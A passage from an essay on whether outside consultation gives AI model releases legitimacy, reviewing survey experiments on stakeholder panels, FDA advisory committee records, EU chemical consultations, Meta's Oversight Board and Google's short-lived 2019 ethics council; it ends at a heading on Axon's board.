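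An outside tester who reports the same fault before three launches and finds it in all three products is more like Folger's participants than like the students with their goal. She also probably knows other testers who agree with her. A company that repeatedly consults the same people and ignores them should therefore expect to lose their goodwill. A company that promises outside review and then skips it may annoy its reviewers more than one that never promised any. These are guesses from small laboratory studies, but they are consistent with the complaint of the New Haven residents who had sat through too many empty meetings.

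### Onlookers in Belgium

People who aren't consulted don't get the satisfaction of speaking, so consultation can affect them only through what they learn about it, which is usually a sentence or two in the news.

In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) tested whether consultation makes people accept a decision. Their participants were 2,138 Belgian citizens and about 220 leaders of companies in food processing, packaging, retailing and hospitality. Everyone read a fictional newspaper article about a proposal by the European Environment Agency to require organic packaging for all food. The rule would reduce plastic pollution but cost the industry money and probably raise prices.

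Each participant read one of five versions of the article, assigned at random. In one, the agency had involved neither business nor consumer groups. In three others, it had consulted a committee of business groups, citizen groups or both. In the last, it had held a public consultation open to anyone. Participants then answered three questions about how the agency had made the decision, such as how fair the process was, and three about the decision itself. The researchers converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1. The table gives the average acceptance of the procedure.

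| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to take part | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens thought no better of a committee of business groups than of no consultation at all. They rated the mixed committee highest, although the researchers had expected the public consultation to come first. One possible reason is that readers know who sits on a mixed committee, whereas anyone may respond to an open invitation, and in practice industry often does. The company leaders also gave the mixed committee the highest score, but each group had fewer than fifty of them, too few to distinguish its score reliably from those of the public consultation and the business committee.

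The mixed committee raised citizens' acceptance of the procedure by 0.17, or about one step on each seven-point question. That is a fairly large effect for a few words in a newspaper article, but it only brought average acceptance to the middle of the scale.

No form of consultation had a statistically significant effect on either group's acceptance of the decision. Citizens averaged about 0.71 on the acceptance scale and company leaders about 0.60. Beyers and Arras suggest that many respondents may have liked the rule so much that they didn't care how the agency had arrived at it. But 40% of the citizens and 63% of the company leaders either disapproved of the rule or supported it only weakly, so there was still plenty of room for consultation to increase support.

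### A correlation that is easy to overread

Beyers and Arras nevertheless see an indirect benefit, concluding that a procedure people find acceptable makes it easier for opponents of regulation to live with a costly rule. Citizens who accepted the procedure also tended to accept the decision, and the link was strongest on the political right, where people were already less keen on regulation. Among the most right-wing citizens, predicted acceptance of the decision was 0.36 for those who thought worst of the procedure and 0.80 for those who thought best of it.

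This would be good news for a company with an unpopular product, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt it. For consultation to win acceptance for a decision, it has to make the procedure look fairer, and the fairer look then has to change what people think of the decision. The mixed committee achieved the first of these, raising acceptance of the procedure by 0.17. Across all citizens, moving from the bottom to the top of the procedure scale went with a rise of 0.51 in acceptance of the decision. If that whole association were causal, the committee should have raised acceptance of the decision by roughly

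0.17 × 0.51 ≈ 0.09.

The measured change was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02, so the experiment would very likely have detected a rise of 0.09. The committee may also have put people off the decision in some other way that cancelled the benefit, but there is no particular reason to think so. More likely, much of the correlation runs in the other direction, because people who want less plastic are pleased with the rule and so speak well of the agency that proposed it. Beyers and Arras warn against treating the association as causal.

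The average could still hide a benefit confined to a small group of strong opponents. That would matter for an AI release, where opponents are often the people the company most wants to win over. Testing for it would require comparing opponents who read about a mixed committee with opponents who read about none, rather than opponents who liked the procedure with opponents who didn't.

The Belgian figures measure the effect of consultation against a comparison group whose article said the agency had involved no business or consumer groups. The researchers added that statement after a pilot study in which the article didn't mention stakeholders at all, and readers complained that they couldn't judge something they knew nothing about. But no AI company announces that it has consulted nobody. Its realistic alternative to mentioning a panel is to say nothing about consultation, and readers may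 not notice the omission. The effect of consultation compared with silence may therefore be much smaller than the effect measured in Belgium.

### Panels that favour one side

Rasmussen and Reher, in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, looked more closely at which groups are invited. In 2019 they surveyed over 9,000 people in Britain, the United States and Germany about hearings in their national parliaments. Respondents read about two proposals, a tax cut for makers of hybrid cars and a limit on sugar in drinks. Business groups had a stake in both proposals, environmental groups in the tax cut, and consumer groups in the sugar limit.

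The researchers independently randomised whom parliament had invited, whether it had passed the proposal, what each kind of group had wanted, and what the public thought. They could then estimate the effect of each fact, averaged over the others. They had also asked respondents beforehand for their opinion of each policy. Respondents then said whether the process had been fair and democratic, and whether policymakers had considered everyone relevant. The table shows how much each fact lowered the average answer on a five-point scale.

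| What respondents read, or thought | Compared with | Drop in perceived legitimacy of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament invited neither kind of group | Equal numbers of both | 0.95 |
| It invited more business groups | Equal numbers of both | 0.49 |
| It invited more environmental or consumer groups | Equal numbers of both | 0.33 |
| The decision went against both kinds of group | A decision both wanted | 0.34 |
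| 70% of the public opposed the decision | 70% supported it | 0.43 |
| The respondent strongly opposed the decision | Strongly supported it | About 0.65 |

The last figure is based on the assumption that each step from support to opposition lowers the score by the same amount, 0.16 of a point. By this measure, excluding everyone lowered the score more than making a decision the respondent strongly opposed.

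The survey measured people's views of the process, not whether they accepted the decision, so the result doesn't show that procedure matters more than outcome for acceptance. One of the three statements, that policymakers had considered the views of all relevant actors, also nearly repeats what respondents had just read. Someone who had read that parliament invited no stakeholders could disagree with it without having any opinion about legitimacy. Rasmussen and Reher checked each statement separately and found similar patterns, so the wording can't explain the whole effect.

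A panel that leaned towards business did much better here than the business committee in Belgium, which gained no legitimacy among citizens, probably because the other side still had some seats. A hearing with a minority of environmental or consumer groups recovered about half of the legitimacy that parliament lost by inviting nobody. So giving the other side a few seats can add a good deal of perceived legitimacy, even though its members would lose any vote. Arnstein complained about this same arrangement on the public boards of the 1960s.

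The decision itself also affected perceived legitimacy. When business groups had dominated the hearing, perceived legitimacy was about 0.35 lower if the decision suited only them than if it suited both sides. After a balanced hearing, the same difference was about 0.23. But giving the outnumbered side the policy it wanted did not reliably make up for the unbalanced hearing. Rasmussen and Reher connect this with research on all-male panels, which people rated as less fair even when the panels had decided in favour of feminist policies.

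People who thought that business groups were much richer than the other groups, and spoke for much less of society, also minded a great deal when business dominated a panel, while those who saw little difference between the groups hardly cared which had more seats. An AI company therefore can't assume that the public will see a panel of professors as neutral, because people who think universities depend on the industry for money and computing power may see the professors as representing business.

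### When people dislike the decision

These results are encouraging for a company that wants people to think well of its procedures, but usually it also wants them to put up with the release. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that democratic governments can do little to make people accept a policy by changing how they decide on it. They agree that people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair, but they found that outcome favourability was "still overwhelmingly the strongest determinant" of acceptance. This held in surveys with invented scenarios and in field experiments, in schools as well as in large democracies, and for rules as well as for the distribution of benefits.

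Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Governance reforms and public acceptance of regulatory decisions*. They think earlier researchers tested the wrong features of procedures. People may not care much whether officials held a hearing, but they might care what evidence officials rely on and what officials do if a product turns out to be harmful.

Researchers surveyed 9,022 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden about how the European Union should approve pesticides. Each person compared three pairs of randomly assembled procedures and said how strongly they supported each one. Systematic monitoring after approval, with the possibility of taking the pesticide off the market, had the largest positive effect, raising the share of people who supported a procedure by about 22 percentage points. Considering all relevant studies, rather than only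 the manufacturer's, raised support by 15 points, as did relying only on studies by an independent public body. A 3% rise in food prices lowered support by about 8 points.

This is probably the most useful result for AI companies, although the survey wasn't about AI. Releasing a model on the strength of the company's own tests is much like approving a pesticide on the strength of the manufacturer's studies. Respondents wanted outside evidence, but they were just as happy for officials to consider the manufacturer's studies alongside it as to leave them out. They cared even more about what would happen after approval. An AI company that put all its effort into an impressive panel before launch, with no plan to withdraw the model if it caused harm, would be neglecting what respondents valued most.

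Survey respondents then said whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, the best-known weedkiller and a very controversial one. Each person next saw one of the procedures they had rated most highly and said whether they would accept the opposite decision (approval for opponents, a ban for supporters) if officials had reached it through that procedure. The more strongly people supported the procedure, the more willing they were to accept a decision they didn't want. Zeitlin and colleagues call this strong evidence that reforms can win acceptance for controversial decisions.

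This evidence is weaker than it seems, because everyone was shown a favourite procedure. The comparison is between people who loved their favourite and people who only tolerated theirs, and the two groups probably differ in other ways. Someone who strongly supports a scheme for regulating pesticides may just trust regulators, and would then accept an unwelcome decision under almost any scheme. Chance played some part in how much people liked their favourite, since the procedures were random and some people happened to see better ones. A cleaner test would randomly show each person either a procedure they liked or one they disliked, and then announce the unwelcome decision. People were also reminded that they had rated the procedure highly just before they were asked whether they would accept its result, and people like to seem consistent.

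Still, procedure sometimes affects acceptance. Terwel and colleagues (2010), whose work Rasmussen and Reher summarise, ran laboratory experiments with students about carbon capture and storage. The students accepted a decision more readily when a fictional advisory body had included interest groups, and more readily when it included both environmental groups and industry than when it included only one of them. Earle and Siegrist (2008), as Zeitlin and colleagues report, found that stakeholder participation improved people's view of decisions about medical X-rays and radiation therapy, which respondents considered relatively unimportant. It made no difference to people's view of decisions about natural resources in the United States or genetically engineered food in Switzerland, which they considered important.

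People may judge a decision by its procedure when they have no strong opinion of their own, which would explain most of these results. Few students have a firm view on carbon storage, so they look at who took part in the decision. Many Europeans already have a firm view on genetically engineered food, and consulting a committee won't change it. If this is right, consultation would help a company most with releases that hardly anyone was worried about, such as a change to how a chatbot summarises documents. It would help least with models that people feared, where the company would most want the help.

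Explaining the reasons for a decision may do more for its perceived legitimacy than listing the people consulted. Beyers and Arras describe earlier experiments in which detailed information about how officials had reached a decision did little to increase perceived legitimacy and sometimes reduced it. Explaining why officials had chosen the policy worked better. Zeitlin and colleagues add that this benefit seems smaller on politically sensitive subjects such as public safety. So a company with room for one paragraph in its announcement should probably explain why it rejected its advisers' main objection rather than list their qualifications.

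### Experts and juries on social media

All these studies concern governments. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the case of an AI release because it concerns a technology company's decisions. The researchers showed American Facebook users decisions about whether posts could stay up, and varied who they said had made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

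People considered the expert panels more legitimate than either the juries or the algorithm, even though earlier work had suggested that juries would do best because they are independent and represent the users. But whether people agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it, as Esaiasson and colleagues would have predicted.

The preference for experts is somewhat encouraging for AI companies, whose outside advisers are mostly specialists, but it may not extend to every release decision. A user might want experts to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but other users to judge whether it should flirt. Facebook users see posts like the disputed ones every day and can form their own view of each decision. Very few people can judge a model's dangerous capabilities for themselves, so public acceptance of decisions about those capabilities might depend less on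 agreement with the outcome and more on trust in the experts.

The expert panels in this experiment made the decisions themselves, whereas an AI company's advisers only make recommendations. Pan and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show how much credit a company would get for consulting experts and then deciding for itself. If readers assume that a panel which "reviewed" a model also approved it, the company might get as much credit as if the panel had made the decision.

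### What carries over to an AI release

No published experiment seems to have told people about the release of an AI model, varied the outside review it had received, and measured whether they accepted the release. In a related 2025 survey of Americans by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, most respondents wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems. People with that preference might still reject a model that independent experts had passed, or happily use one that nobody outside the company had seen.

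Until somebody runs such an experiment, the studies of governments are the best evidence. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people care who is on a panel, because it appeared in Belgium and, in a somewhat different form, in Britain, the United States and Germany. A panel that leaves out an obvious group of affected people will probably improve people's view of a company's procedure less than one that includes them. A council on teenagers' use of chatbots, for instance, would look better with parents and teenagers on it as well as psychologists. The link between consultation and acceptance of the decision will probably be weak for companies too, at least for releases that people already have opinions about.

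The effects may differ in size for companies. Parliaments and public agencies have some authority to make rules for everyone, including people who dislike them, but companies do not. Consultation might therefore matter more for a company, because it has nothing else to appeal to, or less, because people assume that a business will do whatever makes money. Beyers and Arras worried that even Belgium might be unusual, since Belgians are used to organised interests taking part in policymaking.

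The source of the information also differs. The Belgian respondents read what looked like a newspaper report and had no reason to doubt that the committee had met with its intended members present. Chatbot users usually learn about a company's advisers from the company itself. Sensible readers will discount that, though it isn't clear by how much. Survey respondents also have to read about the consultation, whereas most people who use a new model will never hear of one. An effect of one point on a seven-point scale among survey respondents could therefore be close to zero among the public.

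A better test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could describe the same release to several thousand people and vary what they read about outside review. Some would read nothing about it, and others would read that experts had tested the model, that they had tested it only after the company had fixed the launch date, or that the experts had objected and the company had gone ahead for stated reasons. Half of the accounts would come from the company and half from a newspaper. Participants would say beforehand whether they wanted such a model at all, and afterwards they would say separately what they thought of the procedure and whether they accepted the release.

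Comparing early and late testing would show whether people give a company as much credit for tests that come too late to affect the launch. If they did, announcing outside testing would win acceptance whether or not the testing had any influence. If they stopped giving credit once they knew the dates, companies would have a reason to consult earlier, and readers would have a reason to ask when the testing took place.

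### Why acceptance is not enough

In the Belgian experiment, a sentence in an article mentioning a mixed committee raised the perceived legitimacy of the procedure by a sixth of the scale. The committee did not exist. The European Environment Agency had not proposed the packaging rule and has no formal power to propose such rules. Beyers and Arras told their respondents this afterwards.

The respondents were right that consulting both industry and consumers would count in an agency's favour. But they were judging the procedure described in the article, so their judgment was only as reliable as the article's description. Whether people have good reason to accept a real decision depends on what actually happened, including things that aren't announced.

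Suppose two companies publish the same statement, that twelve independent experts reviewed their new model before its release. One delayed the launch for a month to fix what the experts found, while the other received their report on the morning of the launch and made no changes in response. In a survey, people who had read only the statement would rate both releases as equally legitimate. The survey would miss that the people put at risk by the models had a much better reason to accept the first release. Beyers and Arras recognise this danger, calling it a "possible disturbing implication" that accounts of the policy process could leave citizens open to manipulation.

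People's willingness to go along with a release can't settle whether consultation justified it. If it could, a company could justify any release by advertising it well enough. Some people would say that requiring more than willingness is too strict, because legitimacy is nothing more than that willingness. That is a reasonable definition for predicting protests or lost customers.

Acceptance would be better evidence if people had first learned how the consultation did on the six tests of influence and taken time to think. It would then suggest that there were good reasons to accept the decision, but we would still need to know what those reasons were. Most users might accept a release because they enjoy the product, while the risk falls on a small number of people who don't use it and whom the survey barely reached.

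## Records from other fields: how often decision-makers follow outside advice

Finding out whether advisers change decisions requires a long series of cases in which both the advice and the decision are public. AI companies rarely publish both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has published both for hundreds of drugs. Similar records exist for chemicals in the European Union and for the advice Meta gets from its Oversight Board.

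### How the FDA consults

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends its trial results to the FDA for review. If the results raise a difficult question, FDA staff may take it to an advisory committee. According to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, the staff can usually choose whether to do so. The company and the FDA's reviewers present their readings of the evidence, normally in public, and the committee votes on a question that the FDA has written, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. FDA officials then decide and may ignore the vote.

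Most committee members are doctors and scientists from outside the FDA, but some represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA recruits them itself, and in September it announced a nationwide search for more (FDA, 2026). It also adds temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that temporary members cast half of the votes at 88 meetings. The FDA could use these appointments to get a particular answer. Temporary members' recommendations matched its later action at 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

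The company selling the drug does not choose the committee, though the industry may still have some influence over it. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) reports that patient and consumer representatives often have ties to groups that drug companies fund. RAPS's *Study* adds that at some meetings more than half of them had such ties. A patient group may need the money and still speak honestly, but people might expect these representatives to balance the industry's.

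### Votes and decisions

Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared the advice with the outcome for 376 voting meetings between 2008 and 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, and found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) covered 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. The vote matched the decision in 262 (88%) of the 298 cases where they could compare the two.

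Most of these votes were on new drugs. The table shows how often the FDA's position matched the committee's a year after the vote and in November 2022. The November 2022 count leaves out eight votes because a second vote on the same drug had replaced them.

| Committee's vote | Matched after one year | Matched in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
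| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The two papers differ on how often the FDA is stricter than its advisers, mostly because they measure outcomes at different times. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter in 75% of disagreements. In the later count by Daval and colleagues, 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs were approvals of drugs that the committee had opposed. After one year, however, 22 drugs were still awaiting approval despite a favourable vote, and the FDA had approved 8 despite an unfavourable one, so it was stricter in 73% of disagreements. It later approved most of the 22, along with more of the drugs its committees had opposed.

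A late approval after a negative vote doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisory committee, because the company may have collected new evidence in the meantime. These approvals typically came about 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days after a vote in favour. But the FDA seldom asked the committee about any new evidence. Of the 66 votes against a new drug, 26 eventually ended in approval, and the committee voted again in only 6 of those cases, switching to yes each time. The FDA approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib without waiting for the trial results that its advisers had wanted to see first.

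A match of 88% also sounds more impressive than it is, because both sides say yes most of the time. Among the 207 new-drug votes in the later count, committees favoured 147 drugs and the FDA approved 162. If the FDA had approved the same number without any regard to the votes, the two would still have matched in about 62% of cases:

(147 × 162 + 60 × 45) / 207² ≈ 0.62.

The actual figure, also 88% for new drugs, is well above that, so votes and approvals are clearly correlated. This doesn't show whether the votes caused the approvals.

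### Aducanumab, and asking less often

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease. According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee Meetings*, ten of the eleven committee members had voted against it. Several resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, who told the *New York Times* that it might be the worst approval he could remember. He later studied the committees and co-wrote the 2023 paper. His resignation doesn't affect the paper's counts, but it is relevant to the paper's view that the committees' decline is regrettable.

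The committee did not stop the drug, but its vote was public, so anyone could see that the FDA had departed from its advice and demand a reason. Publicity also helps the FDA when a committee agrees with it. For instance, Daval and colleagues note that the agency cited supportive votes when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children. Manalac (2026), in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, quotes the head of a drug company as saying that the committees give the agency's decisions "a vital social license".

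An agency can avoid the embarrassment of overruling its advisers by not consulting them. The FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised that dose without consulting the committee again. More generally, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*).

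*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, presents the findings of Daval and colleagues as evidence that the FDA avoids its committees before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. That may be right, but the data cover only votes and dates, so they can't establish the FDA's motives. Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of meetings and a greater reliance on the FDA's own reviewers. The decline began years before aducanumab, so that episode can't have caused most of it.

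### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against the committee after three of them, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported. Between 2020 and 2024, it disagreed with committees 16% of the time. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the fall in the number of meetings is better evidence of a change than the disagreements are.

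In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then in charge of drug reviews at the FDA, said he didn't think committee meetings on individual drugs were needed. He later seemed to back away from that view, and left in November. No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Meanwhile the FDA had tried "expert panels", including one on antidepressants in pregnancy, which critics called one-sided. "It seemed they didn't want any real difference of opinion," said Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research charity.

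When the cancer committee met again in April, it voted 6–3 that AstraZeneca had not shown a meaningful benefit from giving its breast cancer drug, camizestrant, earlier than usual. The FDA then asked the company for more analyses and delayed its decision so it could review them, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. The FDA approved the drug in September. A tally of votes and decisions would count this as advice the FDA rejected, but the vote may well have prompted the request for more analyses.

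A July meeting could mislead in the opposite direction. An FDA panel recommended, by narrow majorities, letting specialist pharmacies make medicines from four peptides that the agency had restricted three years earlier over safety concerns. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the result a victory for health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda and noted that there was little evidence that the peptides worked or were safe. If the FDA now lifts the restrictions, it will count as another case of an agency following its advisers, even though its political superiors may have wanted the change all along.

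### How to read biased comments

Many people who respond to a public consultation have something to gain or lose. In *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders*, Ambec and Coria (2024) worked out how a regulator should read such responses, then looked at how the European Union has regulated chemicals.

In the model, a regulator should ban a product if its harm is greater than its benefit. Let r be the benefit divided by the harm, so the regulator should ban the product if r is below 1. Firms and environmental groups both know r, but firms give too little weight to harm and environmental groups give it too much. Suppose firms count every euro of harm as 50 cents, and environmental groups count it as two euros. Then a firm will recommend a ban only if r is below 0.5, and an environmental group will recommend approval only if r is at least 2.

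A regulator who knows this should ban anything that a firm wants banned, because even an adviser that discounts the harm thinks it too great. She should likewise approve anything that an environmental group wants approved. If the firm wants approval and the group wants a ban, as usual, she learns only that r is between 0.5 and 2. She should then listen to a less biased adviser, such as a national authority, even if she doesn't know which way it leans.

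Ambec and Coria tested this on 4,939 comments about chemicals that the European Chemicals Agency had proposed for strict control.

| Who commented | Comments | Share supporting regulation | Average support, chemicals later regulated | Average support, chemicals not regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industry bodies | 3,610 | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| National authorities | 671 | 81% | 90% | 78% |
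| Environmental groups and agencies | 658 | 90% | 94% | 92% |

The last two columns give the average across chemicals, so they may differ from the overall share. Support from firms and from national authorities predicted regulation, even after Ambec and Coria allowed for how hazardous each chemical was and how widely European countries used it. Support from environmental groups made no detectable difference, presumably because they nearly always gave it.

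Other results fit the model badly. Under the model, one firm's support should have been enough to get a chemical regulated, but at least one firm supported regulation for 40% of the chemicals that were later regulated and 52% of those that were not. Opposition from environmental groups should also have been decisive, but it had no clear effect. Firms may also support regulation mainly when the danger is too obvious to deny, in which case officials would probably have acted without them.

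The agency had proposed 202 chemicals by February 2022, and 120 of them ended up on the list. Comments could have blocked at most the other 82, some of which may have failed for other reasons or still been waiting for a decision. Firms wrote nearly three-quarters of the comments and almost always objected, but most of the chemicals were listed anyway.

The same reasoning applies to advice on AI releases, as long as the advisers know enough to judge. A campaigner who opposes most releases but supports this one tells the company more than an investor who supports them all, and an investor who asks for a delay deserves close attention. In the earlier illustration, the chance that the release was unsafe would be 79% if the lenient panel objected, compared with 64% if the stricter panel did.

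### Meta's Oversight Board

The FDA and the European Commission are public bodies, but Meta is a company taking advice about its own products. Meta's Oversight Board issues binding rulings on particular posts and also recommends changes to the company's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations but need not adopt them.

Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* describes a case in which Meta left up an AI-generated sexualised video of an Instagram user's friend after the user reported it. The Board overruled Meta, which had to take the video down. The Board also recommended that Meta's policy on sexual exploitation cover AI-generated impersonations of this kind, but Meta was free to refuse.

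Rulings like this one are unusually good evidence of the Board's influence because Meta's own decision is recorded first. The Board can also change an outcome without ruling against Meta. Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* uses the term "summary decisions" for cases in which Meta changed its mind about a post after the Board had picked the case for review. But a ruling directly decides only one or a few posts, so it has a narrower reach than a recommendation that changes the rules for billions of users.

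Meta and its Oversight Board give different figures for how often Meta follows the Board's recommendations. In autumn 2022, Meta's *Key Highlights* (2022) reported that Meta had committed to implementing, or was exploring, 75% of the 130 recommendations made so far. For the same quarter, the Board counted 27% as fully or partly implemented, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta paid more attention to the oversight board in the third quarter*.

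The Board's figure has since risen from 27%. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's own five-year report, says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The rise is plausible because many changes take years, but the two figures may count partial implementation differently. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025. Meta's appendix to that report sorts 89 recommendations by status, with 21 complete and 66 in progress or marked as long-term. The appendix lists fewer than a third of the 326, so its counts don't give an overall rate.

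Meta's categories favour Meta. It may explore a recommendation and then reject it. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* explains that the company also marks a recommendation as complete once it has done what it promised in its response, which can be only part of what the Board asked for. If the Board asked for a warning in fifty languages and Meta agreed to ten, Meta would mark the recommendation as complete after the tenth. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists a separate category for changes that Meta says it has made, or had already made, without publishing proof.

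A percentage also counts trivial and important recommendations equally, and it leaves out decisions on which Meta never asked for advice. In January 2025 Meta loosened several of its rules on speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board criticised the changes in April and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By then the Board could only ask Meta to repair or reverse a policy already in place.

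Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice before expanding Community Notes, the user-written notes that replaced fact-checking, to other countries. This is about as close as the Board has come to a release decision. According to *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026), the Board listed conditions, such as armed conflict or an approaching election, under which Meta should leave a country out or wait, but did not tell Meta to stop the expansion. The advice came in time for every country except the United States, and Meta may reject it.

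Meta also pays for the Board, through a trust that keeps it legally separate, and has promised money through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). This advance funding makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling, though Meta will still decide whether to renew the funding.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

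Suppose a panel and an agency each judge 95 out of every 100 drugs correctly, make their mistakes independently, and never learn what the other thinks. They will agree on about 90 drugs out of 100 (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905) without either influencing the other. These figures are invented, but they give slightly more agreement than the FDA has with its committees.

Real advisers and officials have even more reason to agree, because they read the same evidence and the advisers often hear the officials' opinion of it. Before the vote on camizestrant, an FDA reviewer told the committee what the agency thought was wrong with the trial (Fierce Biotech, *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal*). Agreement may therefore reflect the agency's influence on its advisers. Advisers may also guess what the agency will do and vote accordingly, or the agency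 may set up the committee to favour the decision it wants. Daval and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with the simpler one that the FDA finds its advisers convincing.

How often an organisation follows advice also depends on which cases it refers. An AI company could consult its council about a new voice for its assistant but not about a model that can attack computer networks, and then truthfully report that it had never gone against the council's advice. The FDA probably refers harder cases, since it tends to call a committee when the evidence is difficult. That makes its 88% more impressive than the same figure would be for easy cases.

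The best way to measure how much advice changes decisions would be to choose at random which cases receive it. An agency would record a provisional decision in every borderline case, send a random half to a panel, and count how often its final decision differed in each group. If it changed 5% of its decisions without a panel and 20% with one, consultation would have changed about 15 of every 100 decisions reviewed. The comparison is needed because officials sometimes change their minds anyway, for instance when new data arrive. An AI company could do the same with its smaller releases, where a missed review would do little harm.

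Without a randomised experiment, researchers could compare drugs that won a committee's support by one vote with drugs that lost by one. Such drugs should be about equally good, so a big difference in how often the FDA approves them would suggest that the majority itself matters. Finding no difference would be less informative, because officials can see that 8–7 and 7–8 are nearly the same result and may take both seriously. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed more often with divided committees. Officials may pay attention to the margin, or divided committees may just have had the hardest cases.

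### What AI companies lack

A drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, and the seller, the adviser and the decision-maker are separate. An AI company is usually both the seller and the decision-maker, and it often picks the adviser too. Unlike the FDA, it loses money if it follows advice to delay, so the FDA's record is a poor guide to how often an AI company would follow advice. Meta's record is a better guide, but it mostly concerns posts and the rules for them, where complying with the Board usually costs much less than holding back a product.

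The law doesn't require the FDA to follow its advisory committees and seldom requires it to consult them, so the agency has been able to hold fewer meetings. When it does hold one, the law requires it, with rare exceptions, to admit the public. No such rule applies to AI companies' own councils. If a council voted ten to one against a launch, the company could go ahead and announce that it had consulted eleven experts, and the public would learn about the vote only if one of those experts disclosed it.

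## Case histories: company advisory boards on ethics and well-being

Outsiders know how Google, Axon and OpenAI treated their advisory boards mostly because something went wrong and people talked about it. If a board gave good advice in private and the company followed it, the story would probably never make the news, so these three cases can't show how often advisory boards fail. They are more useful for seeing where trouble starts and what members can do once a company has decided to ignore them.

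### Google's council, 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. Time reported that year that Google had asked eight outsiders to advise it on ethical questions about products such as facial recognition, and on bias in algorithms. The council was supposed to help Google apply the AI principles it had adopted a year earlier, after an employee revolt made the company retreat from a military contract.

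The academic Alessandro Acquisti left the council within a week. He wrote on Twitter that it was not the "right forum" for such questions, according to Mobile World Live. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on gay and transgender people and on immigration. Other critics objected to a member from a drone company with links to the US military. Google then ended the council, saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted".

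Google's council never advised on anything, so four of the six tests of influence (timing, information, publication and response) can't be applied to it. Its scope was advisory, and it did badly on independence because Google had picked every member.

Google may have invited James either to speak for conservatives or for her knowledge of AI. But conservatives had not chosen her to represent them, just as the tenants in the earlier example had not chosen the three whom the landlord consulted, and critics could fairly question what she knew about AI. Google had no selection procedure to cite, so it had to defend each appointment as its own choice.

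If Google had instead let several outside bodies, such as a computing society and a civil liberties group, fill the seats, it could have told critics that it had not stacked the council. This probably wouldn't have satisfied the petitioners, who objected to James's views and not to how she got her seat. People might also have argued over the choice of outside bodies. But a council can more easily survive a dispute over one member if the company isn't the only one defending her.

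Google's employees had now changed the company's plans twice in about a year without holding a seat on any governing or advisory body. That fits Selznick's view that organisations give way to people who can hurt them.

### Axon's board, 2019 and 2022

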